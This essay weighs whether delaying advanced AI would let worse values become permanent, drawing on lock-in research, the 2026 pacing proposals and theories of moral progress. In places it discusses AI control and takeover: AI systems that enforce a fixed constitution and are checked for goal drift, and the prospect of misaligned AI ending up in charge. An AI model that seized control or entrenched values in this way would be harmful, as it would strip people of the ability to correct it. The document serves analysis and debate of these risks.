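# Whether the values in charge after a delay in AI would be worse than today's

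## Why the date of advanced AI could fix which values last

Advanced AI (many writers say artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and so could transform the economy and the balance of power. Most of the debate about its timing is about safety, particularly whether developers need more time to learn how to control such systems. A smaller debate concerns values. If whoever holds power when advanced AI arrives can use it to make their values last for a very long time, then the date of arrival partly determines whose values last, because different people will hold power in 2028, 2038 and 2060. Some writers fear that a delay would let a less liberal world set those values. Others expect the extra time to improve both values and safety. The dispute matters this much only if values can become nearly permanent, which has never happened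 so far.

### Why no one's values have lasted

The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, and gave his monuments names meaning they would stand forever. After his death the old religion gradually returned and many of the monuments came down. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) use both examples in *AGI and Lock-in*, and attribute the instability of past regimes to a few causes. Outsiders invade or set an unsettling example, soldiers or subjects rebel, and rulers age and die, leaving heirs who disagree with them. New technologies also favour new values, as farming favoured hierarchy and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

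It is unclear how much of this is due to death alone. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged, so a cure for ageing would not be enough to make dictators' rule permanent.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people who wanted to control the future have lacked the means. They died, they could not choose the next generation's values, and they could not set up institutions that would reliably pursue their goals after their deaths. Technology could remove all of these limits, so MacAskill thinks it is a mistake to assume that history will stay in flux indefinitely. A roulette wheel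 is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still ends in one slot. This analogy shows only that flux can end, and we would need to identify a mechanism to have a reason to think that it will.

### How AI could hold values still

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out, and only a much smaller set of possibilities has a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is *global value lock-in*. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values from outside that set.

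Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) uses a more familiar definition of lock-in, in which key aspects of civilisation become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid it because it requires saying who is able to make the change, which is unclear when somebody has designed the beings in question not to want it. Their test is instead how probable change is, so a dictator who could step down tomorrow but never will has locked something in. They admit that this test does not separate a rash decision from a thoughtful one. It counts a society as locked in whether it froze its first guess about justice or reflected for centuries and is now unlikely to change its mind.

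To illustrate their central argument, MacAskill supposes that after advanced AI arrives, one country, company or alliance has military dominance and wants a constitution, however intricate, to stay in force indefinitely.

1. It trains an AI system that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that system the power to enforce. The system might run the country outright, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal machines, and refer disputes to the constitutional AI.
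3. It stores copies of the system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) in several places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. From time to time it reloads the original system, which checks whether the working systems, having gone on learning, still have their original goals.

MacAskill's comparison is with a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

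Storing data reliably is ordinary engineering. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a given period, independently of the others. A majority vote among three copies then goes wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and among five about 0.001 per cent. The error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, and a similar method protects calculation. It matters more that one could store a mind and put new questions to it. The people who wrote the Bible left a text, and no one can ask them about technologies they never imagined.

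Drift is the harder problem. An AI system that enforces anything must keep learning about a changing world, and its goals might change as it learns, since in humans, at least, values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions of every kind. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes procedures to prevent this but does not prove they would work. For a difficult case, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original judge, give them the evidence in different orders and let them argue it out. It could also have less-informed copies question better-informed ones, and reset the working systems often. If some argument reliably unsettled the judges, a sufficiently worried institution could keep them away from it and, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technical progress. This last option is ugly, but it shows that an institution willing to accept stagnation could easily keep its values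 stable.

Dominance by a single power is the simplest case. MacAskill thinks that without it, a country could still set up the same arrangement within its own borders, and rivals could bind each other by treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would respect the terms. Permanence could also be reached in stages. A government that is secure for ten years can use them to make itself secure for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure the next forty, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". The values that last need not be bad, since the same methods could protect elections or basic rights.

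### Doubts, and a number

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that all this is feasible. They consider their arguments about storing values and defending a dominant institution solid, but are less sure about aligning AI (making it pursue the goals its designers intend) and preventing drift. They are most confident of stability for millions of years on Earth. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, setting aside encounters with aliens. They also assume that someone solves alignment. If no one solves it in time, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, and then it hardly matters which humans held power beforehand.

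The economist Robin Hanson is unpersuaded by MacAskill's argument. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations are already more or less immortal, yet their values change, as do those of software. Immortality doesn't guarantee control of the world either, since many immortals could compete with one another. MacAskill therefore needs a power that both keeps its values stable and takes over. Hanson finds only one scenario that might produce such a power, in which a single AI rapidly outgrows everyone else, and he doubts that scenario.

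Hanson's point about firms is weaker than his point about takeover. No firm has been able to reload its founder and ask for a ruling, and resets and fresh judges are meant to counter the kind of drift he describes. But the argument that an institution could defeat all challengers does rest on the assumption that it has uncontested military and economic dominance. If power stays divided and competition keeps selecting among values, the fittest values may win in the end whoever starts ahead, and the date of advanced AI would matter much less. It would also matter less if careful moral reflection led everyone to similar conclusions from any starting point, a possibility that Finnveden and his co-authors leave open.

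In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than extinction or human disempowerment by AI. Most of the variance would therefore remain. Variance here measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, weighted by their probability. A fall of a third would narrow the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of spread, by about 18 per cent. MacAskill does not derive his figure from a model. Holden Karnofsky, who also relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that his earlier treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

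Without lock-in, it would matter much less in the long run whether values were worse after a delay. A generation with bad values would still do harm, perhaps a great deal, but its successors could change course.

### What the question compares

The question is whether the people who would steer advanced AI after a delay would have worse values than those who would steer it if nobody held it back. Both arrival dates lie in the future, so today's values matter here only as evidence about values at the earlier date. That date may be close. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of AI, begins within ten years. Even if the later values would be worse, that would not settle whether to delay, because safety matters too.

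People mainly fear losing liberal and cosmopolitan values. Liberal values are support for individual rights, limits on power, toleration and government by consent. Cosmopolitan values are concern for people regardless of nation or group. A state can be liberal without being cosmopolitan if it protects every freedom of its own citizens but disregards the welfare of foreigners.

"Prevailing values" can mean what the public believes, as measured by opinion surveys; what institutions enforce, such as the rights that courts uphold in practice; or what the controllers of AI want, meaning the executives, officials and commanders whose instructions the most capable systems follow. These often differ. A tolerant public can live under a government that jails journalists, and a court can protect a minority whom most voters dislike. Since value lock-in concerns the values of powerful actors, the controllers'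 wishes affect it most directly. Public opinion affects it only to the extent that elections, laws, employees or customers make the controllers follow it.

Advanced AI could loosen that hold. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that a regime whose critical functions run on loyal AI no longer has to fear a coup by its own supporters. MacAskill adds that most new minds will probably be AI, with preferences that somebody chooses, so a dictator might rule a population that sincerely approves of him. If the public became more tolerant during a delay, that would then have little long-run effect unless the people who end up controlling advanced AI also became more tolerant before they had it.

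### How long a delay

A delay means that advanced AI arrives later than it otherwise would. A short delay of about one year leaves little time for public attitudes to change, though a single election can replace an important controller. During a medium delay of five to ten years, several elections pass, institutions can decay or recover, and a different company or country may take the lead. A long delay of thirty years or more also brings generational replacement, in which average attitudes change because older people die and younger people with different attitudes reach adulthood. Existing AI would stay in use during any delay and might keep improving.

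Nothing companies did in 2026 amounts to even a short delay. OpenAI paused training on its most capable model for a little over two weeks, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, called for a general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. He proposed that training continue, but with independent evaluators inside each company, a coordinated pace among companies in democracies, and, as far as possible, agreement with authoritarian governments.

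The first official reactions were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China and issued an accord that favours measures similar to the embedded evaluators, but neither delays AI development.

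Anthropic then went a little further alone. It delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had wanted a full stop, considered the offer extremely small (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed writing a longer waiting period into law, but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

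A six-week pause in pretraining would delay advanced AI by less than six weeks, because other research would continue. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of what each measure would achieve. The distributions are wide, and Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low.

| Measure | Estimated delay, according to Lifland |
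|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model assists AI research | About 4 weeks, for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait, as in Amodei's proposed law | About 3.5–5 months, for the same milestone |

Automation of nearly all white-collar work is the milestone nearest to advanced AI, so even the proposed law would provide less than half of the shorter period that Amodei asked for in September. Lifland and his colleagues believe that getting the risk very low requires many years, which means a medium delay or longer. They also think that such a long slowdown probably requires a deal with China, because the American lead is much too short to cover it. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining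 Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Without such a deal, a medium delay by American companies alone could change who controls advanced AI by letting someone else build it first.

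## The case that later values would be worse

Writers who fear that a delay would put a less liberal world in charge of AI usually make the argument in a paragraph or two. The strongest form of the argument has four premises.

1. Advanced AI will fix values to a large degree, so the values in charge when it arrives will last.
2. Liberal and cosmopolitan values are unusually strong now by historical standards, and they are likely to weaken.
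3. AI built soon would carry today's values.
4. The expected loss from worse values exceeds whatever a delay gains, mainly in safety.

The first three are empirical, although the first concerns a technology that nobody has built yet. Calling the weakening in the second a loss also requires a standard of value. The fourth is partly empirical, since it depends on how much risk a delay removes, but it also depends on how bad an illiberal future would be compared with extinction, which no evidence can settle.

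The two halves of the second premise are less connected than they look. If values drift at random, they are as likely to improve as to worsen, and the best guess is that in 2060 they will be about as liberal as today. If values follow a long upward trend, that explains why they are unusually liberal now, and the trend may continue. The unusual strength of liberal values is a reason to expect them to weaken only if something temporary supports them, and economic growth may be one such support.

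The claim that AI built soon would carry today's values assumes that developers can already give an AI system the values they choose. People mostly want a delay because they doubt this. A system that escaped control would carry nobody's values, and even under good control it would carry its controllers' values rather than the public's. In an online discussion in 2019, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that if Google built an AI that deferred to its makers, the system would probably have to share Google's ideology, treating beliefs that were unacceptable inside the company as almost certainly false, whatever the evidence.

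As for the fourth premise, people who care most about the distant future have usually concluded that safety should come first. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes their view that AI threatens human existence and that such threats have extraordinary moral weight. It traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises his earlier result as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. But a permanently illiberal future might also be an enormous loss, so the argument from values can appeal to the same concern for the distant future.

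Let S be the survival probability, the chance that advanced AI arrives without causing a catastrophe, meaning extinction or permanent loss of human control. Let Q be quality given survival, the expected value of the long-run future if we avoid catastrophe. If we give catastrophe a value of zero, the expected value of the future is S × Q. If a delay raises S from 80 to 85 per cent, worse later values would make it harmful overall only if they lowered Q by more than about 6 per cent.

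### Growth and tolerance

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that rising living standards make societies more tolerant, open and democratic, and that stagnation makes them less so. People judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. When most of them live better than they used to, they care less about staying ahead of their neighbours, so they are less resistant to immigrants or minorities advancing. When incomes stall, they can feel successful only by doing better than other people. If growth in rich countries came to depend on AI, a long delay might therefore make those countries less tolerant.

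The historical record is mixed. Friedman himself treats the American 1930s as an exception, since the Depression that helped bring Hitler to power in Germany led to the New Deal in the United States. China's economy grew very fast for decades, but the country did not become a democracy. American support for same-sex marriage kept rising through the slump after the 2008 financial crisis. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Yared, 2008) found that although rich countries are more democratic than poor ones, countries whose incomes rose faster in the late twentieth century did not tend to become more democratic. The study measures political institutions, so it is only indirect evidence of how tolerant people are.

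In the 2019 discussion, Dai argued with another participant about a related theory, that moral change is fairly predictable as societies get richer. The other participant gave as examples gay rights and explicit policies against slavery, racism and torture. Dai answered that Russia and China adopted communism when they were extremely poor and for a time were ahead of the United States in gender equality. The other participant replied that Russia in the early twentieth century was rich compared with countries in earlier centuries, which defends the theory but makes it very hard to refute.

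I would not put much weight on slower growth as a reason to expect values to decline during a delay. Even if Friedman is right, postponing advanced AI would not necessarily end growth, since economies grew for two centuries without it and existing AI would stay in use. His mechanism also requires most people to become better off, so advanced AI that enriched mainly its owners might do little for tolerance.

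### A world that never gets AI

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a much gloomier forecast in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his review of a debate about pausing AI. If nobody ever builds AI, he expects the future to be "short and grim". He thinks humanity would most likely kill itself with synthetic biology. Otherwise he expects some combination of technological and economic stagnation, rising totalitarianism, illiberalism and mob rule, collapsing fertility and "dysgenics" (a supposed genetic deterioration of the population). Together these would impoverish the world and make its institutions decay faster. He puts the chance that within a hundred years we are dead or "careening towards Venezuela" at 50 per cent or more. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent.

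He explicitly declines to conclude from this that we should build AI quickly. He expects the social decline to take a few generations to reach crisis level, and he normally spends little time worrying about it because he expects new technology to change everything first. The forecast applies if we ban every technology that could do so. Besides AI, the only one he knows of is genetic enhancement, which he considers even easier to ban.

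Alexander thinks that short, carefully tailored pauses could greatly improve the chance that AI goes well without adding much to the risk of collapse. He would consider two kinds. A "surgical" pause would come just before dangerous AI and last no longer than the top developers' lead over their rivals. A "regulatory" pause would last until governments had prepared, for instance by setting up an agency to monitor frontier models. He also doubts that any pause could last forever, because computers and algorithms keep improving until almost anyone can train a powerful system. A forecasting tool he used at the time gave 2040 as the date of the singularity, when AI transforms the world. The most drastic limits on computing power he could enter delayed it only to 2070. This partly reassured him.

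MacAskill similarly worries about stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he suggests that technological progress could stall as populations shrink and ideas become harder to find. A civilisation might stall when it can make engineered pathogens but doesn't yet have good defences against them. He compares such a civilisation to a climber on a sheer cliff, who will tire and fall if he stays where he is.

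These are reasons to fear giving up advanced technology permanently. They support the argument from values less well, because in a world that never gets AI, nobody uses AI to lock in bad values. The argument requires AI to arrive during the decline, in a society that has become illiberal but can still build it. Values also account for only part of Alexander's 50 per cent. He considers death from synthetic biology the most likely outcome, and that could happen to a tolerant society too. He offers the number as a personal estimate and does not derive it from a model.

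*Pause For Thought* prints objections from two participants in the debate. Matthew Barnett, who had warned that a pause might drag on indefinitely, thought it inconsistent to dismiss a worldwide ban on AI as far-fetched while predicting worldwide totalitarianism and fertility collapse. Alexander replied that governments can effectively ban things without trying, by making them annoying. He reasoned that this would not hold AI back for decades, but past cases led him to say "maybe". If it did, he added, civilisation might lose its capacity for technological advance before AI arrived.

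Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, objected that most people asking for a pause want a long one, so Alexander's support for short ones does not extend to their proposal. She also asked him to consider that nobody may ever solve alignment. If so, his forecast leaves no safe option, because a society would decline if it refused AI and lose control if it built it.

### Harm from the pause itself

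If the pause itself made values worse, the decline could take years rather than generations. Bostrom lists ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is that it leads to a recession and general pessimism, and people come to see the world as a zero-sum battle for limited resources and become more tribal and more inclined to conflict. This resembles Friedman's mechanism, but over a few years. Bostrom also suggests that agitation for a pause could radicalise some people, and could polarise opinion until institutions cannot pass careful safety policy. A pause would also leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI might have helped with. He adds that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the future in a totalitarian direction.

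A pause could cause a recession if investors suddenly lost the returns they had borrowed and built for. This could happen even though critics seem right that we can be rich without advanced AI, since the world was prosperous before AI and its economy is far from dependent on systems that do not yet exist. The depth of the recession would depend on how much spending relied on future systems and how abruptly the pause began. Most recessions end within a few years, so for one to make later values worse, the damage would have to reach those who control AI and last until the pause ended.

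The other harms on the list are just as uncertain. People already quarrel bitterly about AI, even though its development hasn't been paused. More advanced AI might protect us from some dangers but create others, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about its net effect. Bostrom assigns no probabilities to the harms and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

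Values play no part in Bostrom's calculations, which mostly favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In the simplest version, successful superintelligence raises average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so building it lengthens expected life if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. The calculations count only the interests of people who already exist. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, and that Bostrom never discusses whether people consent to the risk. In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he would not endorse the restriction to existing people, all things considered. The argument from values is about a future whose inhabitants are nearly all unborn, so his result cannot support its fourth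 premise.

### A creed that will not wait

A delay could also go wrong suddenly, without any long-term decline. Dai used to think that if the world could coordinate well enough to hold back AI, it could spend centuries or even millennia working out how to build an aligned superintelligence. He became more pessimistic after studying recent cultural change in the United States. It seemed to him that moral change came from unstable and poorly understood social dynamics rather than from philosophers gradually converging on the truth.

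The mechanism Dai had in mind was virtue signalling, in which people display the moral commitments that others reward. People can display a commitment more convincingly if they hold it, so their values follow the rewards. Past some threshold, each display raises the standard for the next, and the virtues that get rewarded are largely an accident of history. Dai's father had lived through the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of the 1960s and 1970s in which young Red Guards publicly humiliated their elders. He used to tell Dai to look out for the next one. Dai had thought it crazy to worry about anything similar in the West, but he no longer thought so.

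The other participant answered that such episodes pass and longer trends then resume. Dai accepted this for the sake of argument, but pointed out that even a short episode could matter. A society going through another Cultural Revolution would be strongly tempted to abandon the delay, build a superintelligent AI as soon as possible and permanently instill its own ideology in the AI, even at a greater risk of disaster. His opponent conceded that this was plausible and important, but doubted that humanity would ever attempt such a long delay. Dai also doubted it, but thought a long delay might be worth pushing for anyway, because he was pessimistic about the more direct routes to aligned AI.

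I find this argument more troubling than the one from gradual decline because it does not require average values to get worse. If any sufficiently powerful group can end a delay, the delay is likely to end when the least patient group has power, and people who are certain they are right have little reason to wait. Suppose, for illustration, that a movement of such people has a 1 per cent chance each year of taking control of AI policy. The chance that it does so at least once is then 10 per cent over ten years and 26 per cent over thirty.

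The same danger exists without a delay, however. A developer that refuses to wait today may also be too sure of itself, and building AI now means accepting whatever values the current leaders have. Dai's scenario also depends on AI being within reach when the movement takes over. If a delay had held back chips and research as well as the final training run, the zealots might lose power before they could finish. (The Cultural Revolution lasted about ten years, and Mao's successors reversed much of it.)

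### One year or thirty

Gradual decline is a much stronger argument against a long delay than a short one. On Alexander's figure of a 20 per cent chance that AI destroys the world, S is 80 per cent. A thirty-year delay that removed the risk completely would raise S to 100 per cent, but a 20 per cent fall in Q would cancel the whole gain. Q would fall that far in thirty years if it shrank by about 0.74 per cent a year, a decline too slow to notice from one year to the next.

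At the same rate of decline, a one-year delay would still be worthwhile if it brought the risk from 20 per cent to below 19.4 per cent. The delay would probably do less harm than that rate implies, because Alexander expects decline to take generations, so the first year should do less damage than the average one. The delay may also reduce risk by an unusually large amount if it comes late. Bostrom assumes that safety work would advance very rapidly in the first weeks or months after AGI-capable systems exist, quickly for about another year, and more slowly after that.

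The argument therefore counts against a one-year delay as well only if that year adds almost no safety or values are liable to change abruptly. An election, a recession or a change in which company leads could cause such a change, but elections can also remove bad leaders, and a better company can take the lead. Opponents of a short delay need a reason to expect that year's changes to be for the worse on balance and to affect the people who control AI. A steep enough decline in democracy might be such a reason.

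They could also argue that a one-year delay may last longer than a year. Barnett cites supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering. Bostrom suggests this could happen because people dread immediate dangers far more than distant ones, so when the launch date arrives they may postpone it, and then do the same at the next date.

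If a one-year pause had a one in ten chance of lasting thirty years, its expected loss in values should include a tenth of the thirty-year loss. At the rate of decline above, that is 2 per cent of Q, nearly three times the loss from the planned year. The longer pause would also bring more safety, which counts in its favour. The risk of overrunning is smaller if a leading developer pauses only by using up its lead over its competitors, because that kind of pause tends to end when one of them catches up.

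## The case that values and institutions would improve

People could correct moral mistakes during a delay in AI, although some writers expect liberal values to decay in that time. Over the last two and a half centuries, prevailing values became much more liberal and cosmopolitan. If the causes of that change persist, and free societies can still notice and correct their errors, the people who control advanced AI in 2060 should have better values than those who would control it in 2030. Today's values may also contain serious mistakes, in which case making them permanent early would be a loss.

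### The record

For most of the eighteenth century, most Britons who thought about the Atlantic slave trade believed it could not be changed. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) describes how quickly this view shifted after a small group of activists came together in London in the late 1780s. Within a few years, petitions were arriving from all over the country and people were boycotting slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

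Women's suffrage in the United States took about as long. Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St. Louis in 1872, and the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not give her the right to vote. The Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women that right, came into force in 1920 (Kellogg 2022, in the review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*).

Moral concern also spread beyond fellow citizens. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, reviewing *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, points out that many people now accept universal human rights, and that animal welfare counts in policy and moral opinion in substantial parts of the world. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago.

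MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless warn against extrapolating from this record. We got our values from the same history that we are judging, so it is no surprise that we approve of where it led. There may also have been only one big wave of change towards liberal values, and it could easily have taken a different direction. They suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. If there was only one wave, abolition, women's suffrage and human rights were parts of a single event, which is a poor basis for forecasting the next thirty years.

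### Was abolition luck?

Scholars have long debated whether abolition was inevitable. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. On that view, slavery would have ended without the abolitionists, who at most hastened it. But research in the 1970s showed that the Atlantic slave economy stayed lucrative well into the nineteenth century. According to Wyman-McCarthy, Williams's claim about free-market ideas has held up better.

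The historian Christopher Brown, on whose work MacAskill relies, attributes the abolition movement to an unusual moment. The American Revolution had filled politics with talk of slavery and freedom, and the loss of the colonies made Britons ask what their empire was for. Opposing the slave trade then became useful to people with other aims, such as Evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted to strengthen their identity as a denomination. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Brown said that abolition was very unlikely given the state of the world in the eighteenth century. He knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to give up slavery, but he admits that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise.

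This account counts against the expectation that time alone will improve values. Brown thinks it never took much insight to see that slavery raises deep moral problems. Greeks and Romans wrote justifications of slavery, which suggests that some people already questioned it, yet it lasted roughly another two thousand years. In Brown's view, ideals were not enough, and change came when it also seemed useful to important people. MacAskill emphasises the choices of activists more than Brown does, but both think events could have gone several ways. A delay would give today's reformers more time, though not necessarily an opening like the one the American Revolution gave the abolitionists.

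### Why the improvement might continue

We could be more confident about the future if we knew of a cause of moral progress that was likely to persist. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell propose such a cause for inclusive morality, which extends moral concern beyond one's own group. They call it a "luxury good" because it becomes widespread and stable only in highly favourable conditions. For much of our evolutionary past, strangers could bring disease, violence or competition for food. Mistaking a dangerous stranger for a harmless one could be fatal, while the opposite mistake meant only missing a chance to cooperate. They argue that people therefore evolved to exclude outsiders when they detect signs of such threats, and can become more inclusive when they don't.

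The threat need not be real. Leaders who gain from hostility can persuade a safe population that outsiders endanger it, and the population's hostile behaviour may then provoke real hostility. Buchanan and Powell describe a manual from Nazi Germany with instructions for schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but make clear that it applied only to racial comrades.

The theory predicts that values will become more inclusive where disease, poverty and violence decline and groups cooperate peacefully, and less inclusive where conditions worsen or people come to believe that they have. It therefore doesn't predict steady progress over the coming decades. It is broader than Benjamin Friedman's theory, which attributes such changes mainly to economic growth. A rich country might stay secure and tolerant through a thirty-year delay even if it grew slowly, or turn against foreigners during a boom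 because enough people felt under attack. A race between hostile states to build advanced AI could make more people feel that way, so a delay the rivals had agreed on might be better for values than one that left them racing.

The theory is hard to test because imagined threats count, and when tolerance declines in a safe country, one can usually find some fear to blame. The theory is also incomplete, since security may leave people free to care about animals or distant strangers but doesn't explain why they start to. Buchanan and Powell's answer is "open-ended normativity", the ability to examine one's own norms and change them. Gibbard is broadly persuaded, but points out that some of the ways people might change their norms would make things worse. We do not yet know why some moral arguments convince people and others fail.

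The philosopher Philip Kitcher relies less on background conditions and more on procedure. He thinks people invented morality as a kind of social technology because their natural sympathy for one another is too limited. In *Moral progress*, he describes improvement as "progress from rather than progress to", meaning that a society progresses by overcoming particular problems and doesn't need to know what a perfect society would look like. His main cases are abolition, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he considers the first two needlessly slow and the last a notable exception.

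Kitcher's method, which he calls democratic contractualism, begins when some people resent something that accepted morality permits. Ideally, a conversation follows that includes the perspectives of everyone affected, allows only proposals consistent with the best information, and requires participants to engage with one another's feelings. A change counts as progress if people would keep it through an indefinite series of such conversations. Kitcher wants people to use this method in practice, and he regards France's Citizens' Convention on Climate as a good start. His account implies that values will improve over the coming decades to the extent that societies listen to the people they now exclude. Progress could be much faster than in the past if governments set up many assemblies like the French one, but his account gives no reason to expect that they will.

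One of Kitcher's commentators objects that much moral progress came about because the oppressed eventually seized some power, rather than through conversation. Kellogg thinks both models miss how conflict itself changes people's habits and beliefs. For example, nobody invited the suffragists to converse, but many American women entered the workforce during the First World War, which undercut the argument that women were too fragile to vote.

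If power matters this much, the case for a delay may be stronger than Kitcher makes it. People can win rights by striking, or by doing work that others need, but only while their labour is valuable. Advanced AI could take away that bargaining power, so groups excluded today may have a better chance of winning concessions before it arrives than afterwards.

### Institutions that correct mistakes

Some optimists rely more on institutions than on people's values. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that markets under democratic government are the best system for the far future, partly because they have coped with radical change before. Their main comparison is with Karl Marx, who correctly identified forces in early industrial economies that pushed wages down and concentrated capital and power, and predicted a crisis that would require a new kind of society. Instead,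 wages rose far above their level in his day, and Goldstein and Salib say inequality is now lower and political power more widely dispersed.

They attribute this to the liberal institutions of the countries that industrialised early. Property rights and freedom of contract produced growth, and elected governments built welfare states for people who would otherwise not have benefited from it. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted the details, or imagined that the kind of person who then mined coal might work as an ultrasound technician a century later.

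Democracies can correct errors even if voters know little about policy. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the government. The losers accept the result because they expect another chance. Goldstein and Salib think this ability to correct errors becomes more valuable as the future becomes less predictable and bad policies become easier to entrench.

Goldstein and Salib see a similar mechanism behind moral progress. Someone who wants to avoid unwelcome moral truths can retreat to the desert, but his views may die with him. An evangelist can spread his views only by talking to people, any of whom might change his mind. Liberal institutions push citizens into such exchanges by making them deal with people they disagree with to get anything done. This produces progress only if open exchange favours true views over merely catchy ones. Goldstein and Salib state this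 condition but do not show that it holds.

The comparison with Marx is also less reassuring than it seems. It covers countries whose liberal institutions survived and leaves out those such as Germany, which industrialised and then lost its democracy. Employers needed the labour of the workers who benefited, and many of those workers eventually gained the vote. Even so, the correction took generations. The first volume of Marx's *Capital* appeared in 1867, and welfare states grew mostly in the twentieth century.

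A medium delay of five to ten years is long enough for voters to replace a bad government and reverse some of its policies. Moral errors usually take much longer to correct. About 45 years passed between the first London campaign against the slave trade and Britain's abolition of slavery, and 48 between Virginia Minor's attempt to register to vote and the Nineteenth Amendment. A one-year delay would therefore allow time for little except reforms that were already nearly complete. Voters also respond mainly to harms they notice in their own lives. Foreigners, animals and future generations have no vote, so a democracy could correct its economic policy many times and still neglect them.

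Goldstein and Salib do not argue for a delay. They doubt that moral progress is an especially important part of the case for liberalism, since markets can serve people's preferences even when participants are selfish. They are also wary of a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year is more than 360 times larger after two centuries, so a society would have to block even modest growth to avoid irreversible changes while it reflected. They worry that this might require illiberal policies, such as a ban on AI development.

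Someone who shares Goldstein and Salib's confidence in liberal institutions might reasonably expect those institutions to cope with advanced AI whenever it arrives. Their argument supports a delay only if error correction works better before advanced AI than after it. The prospect of lock-in would be a reason to think it does, but Goldstein and Salib are sceptical of lock-in too. No institution has ever had the dominance that the argument for lock-in assumes, and they see no obvious path to such dominance if advanced AI emerges in liberal democracies.

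### What today's values may get wrong

Even someone who doubts all these forecasts of progress can object to making today's values permanent. Humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now supplies tens of billions of animals a year. If chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, this is a moral catastrophe that most people treat as normal. If defenders of factory farming wrote the kind of permanent constitution that MacAskill imagines, AI might protect the practice for millions of years. People could be just as indifferent to digital minds, which developers might design never to complain.

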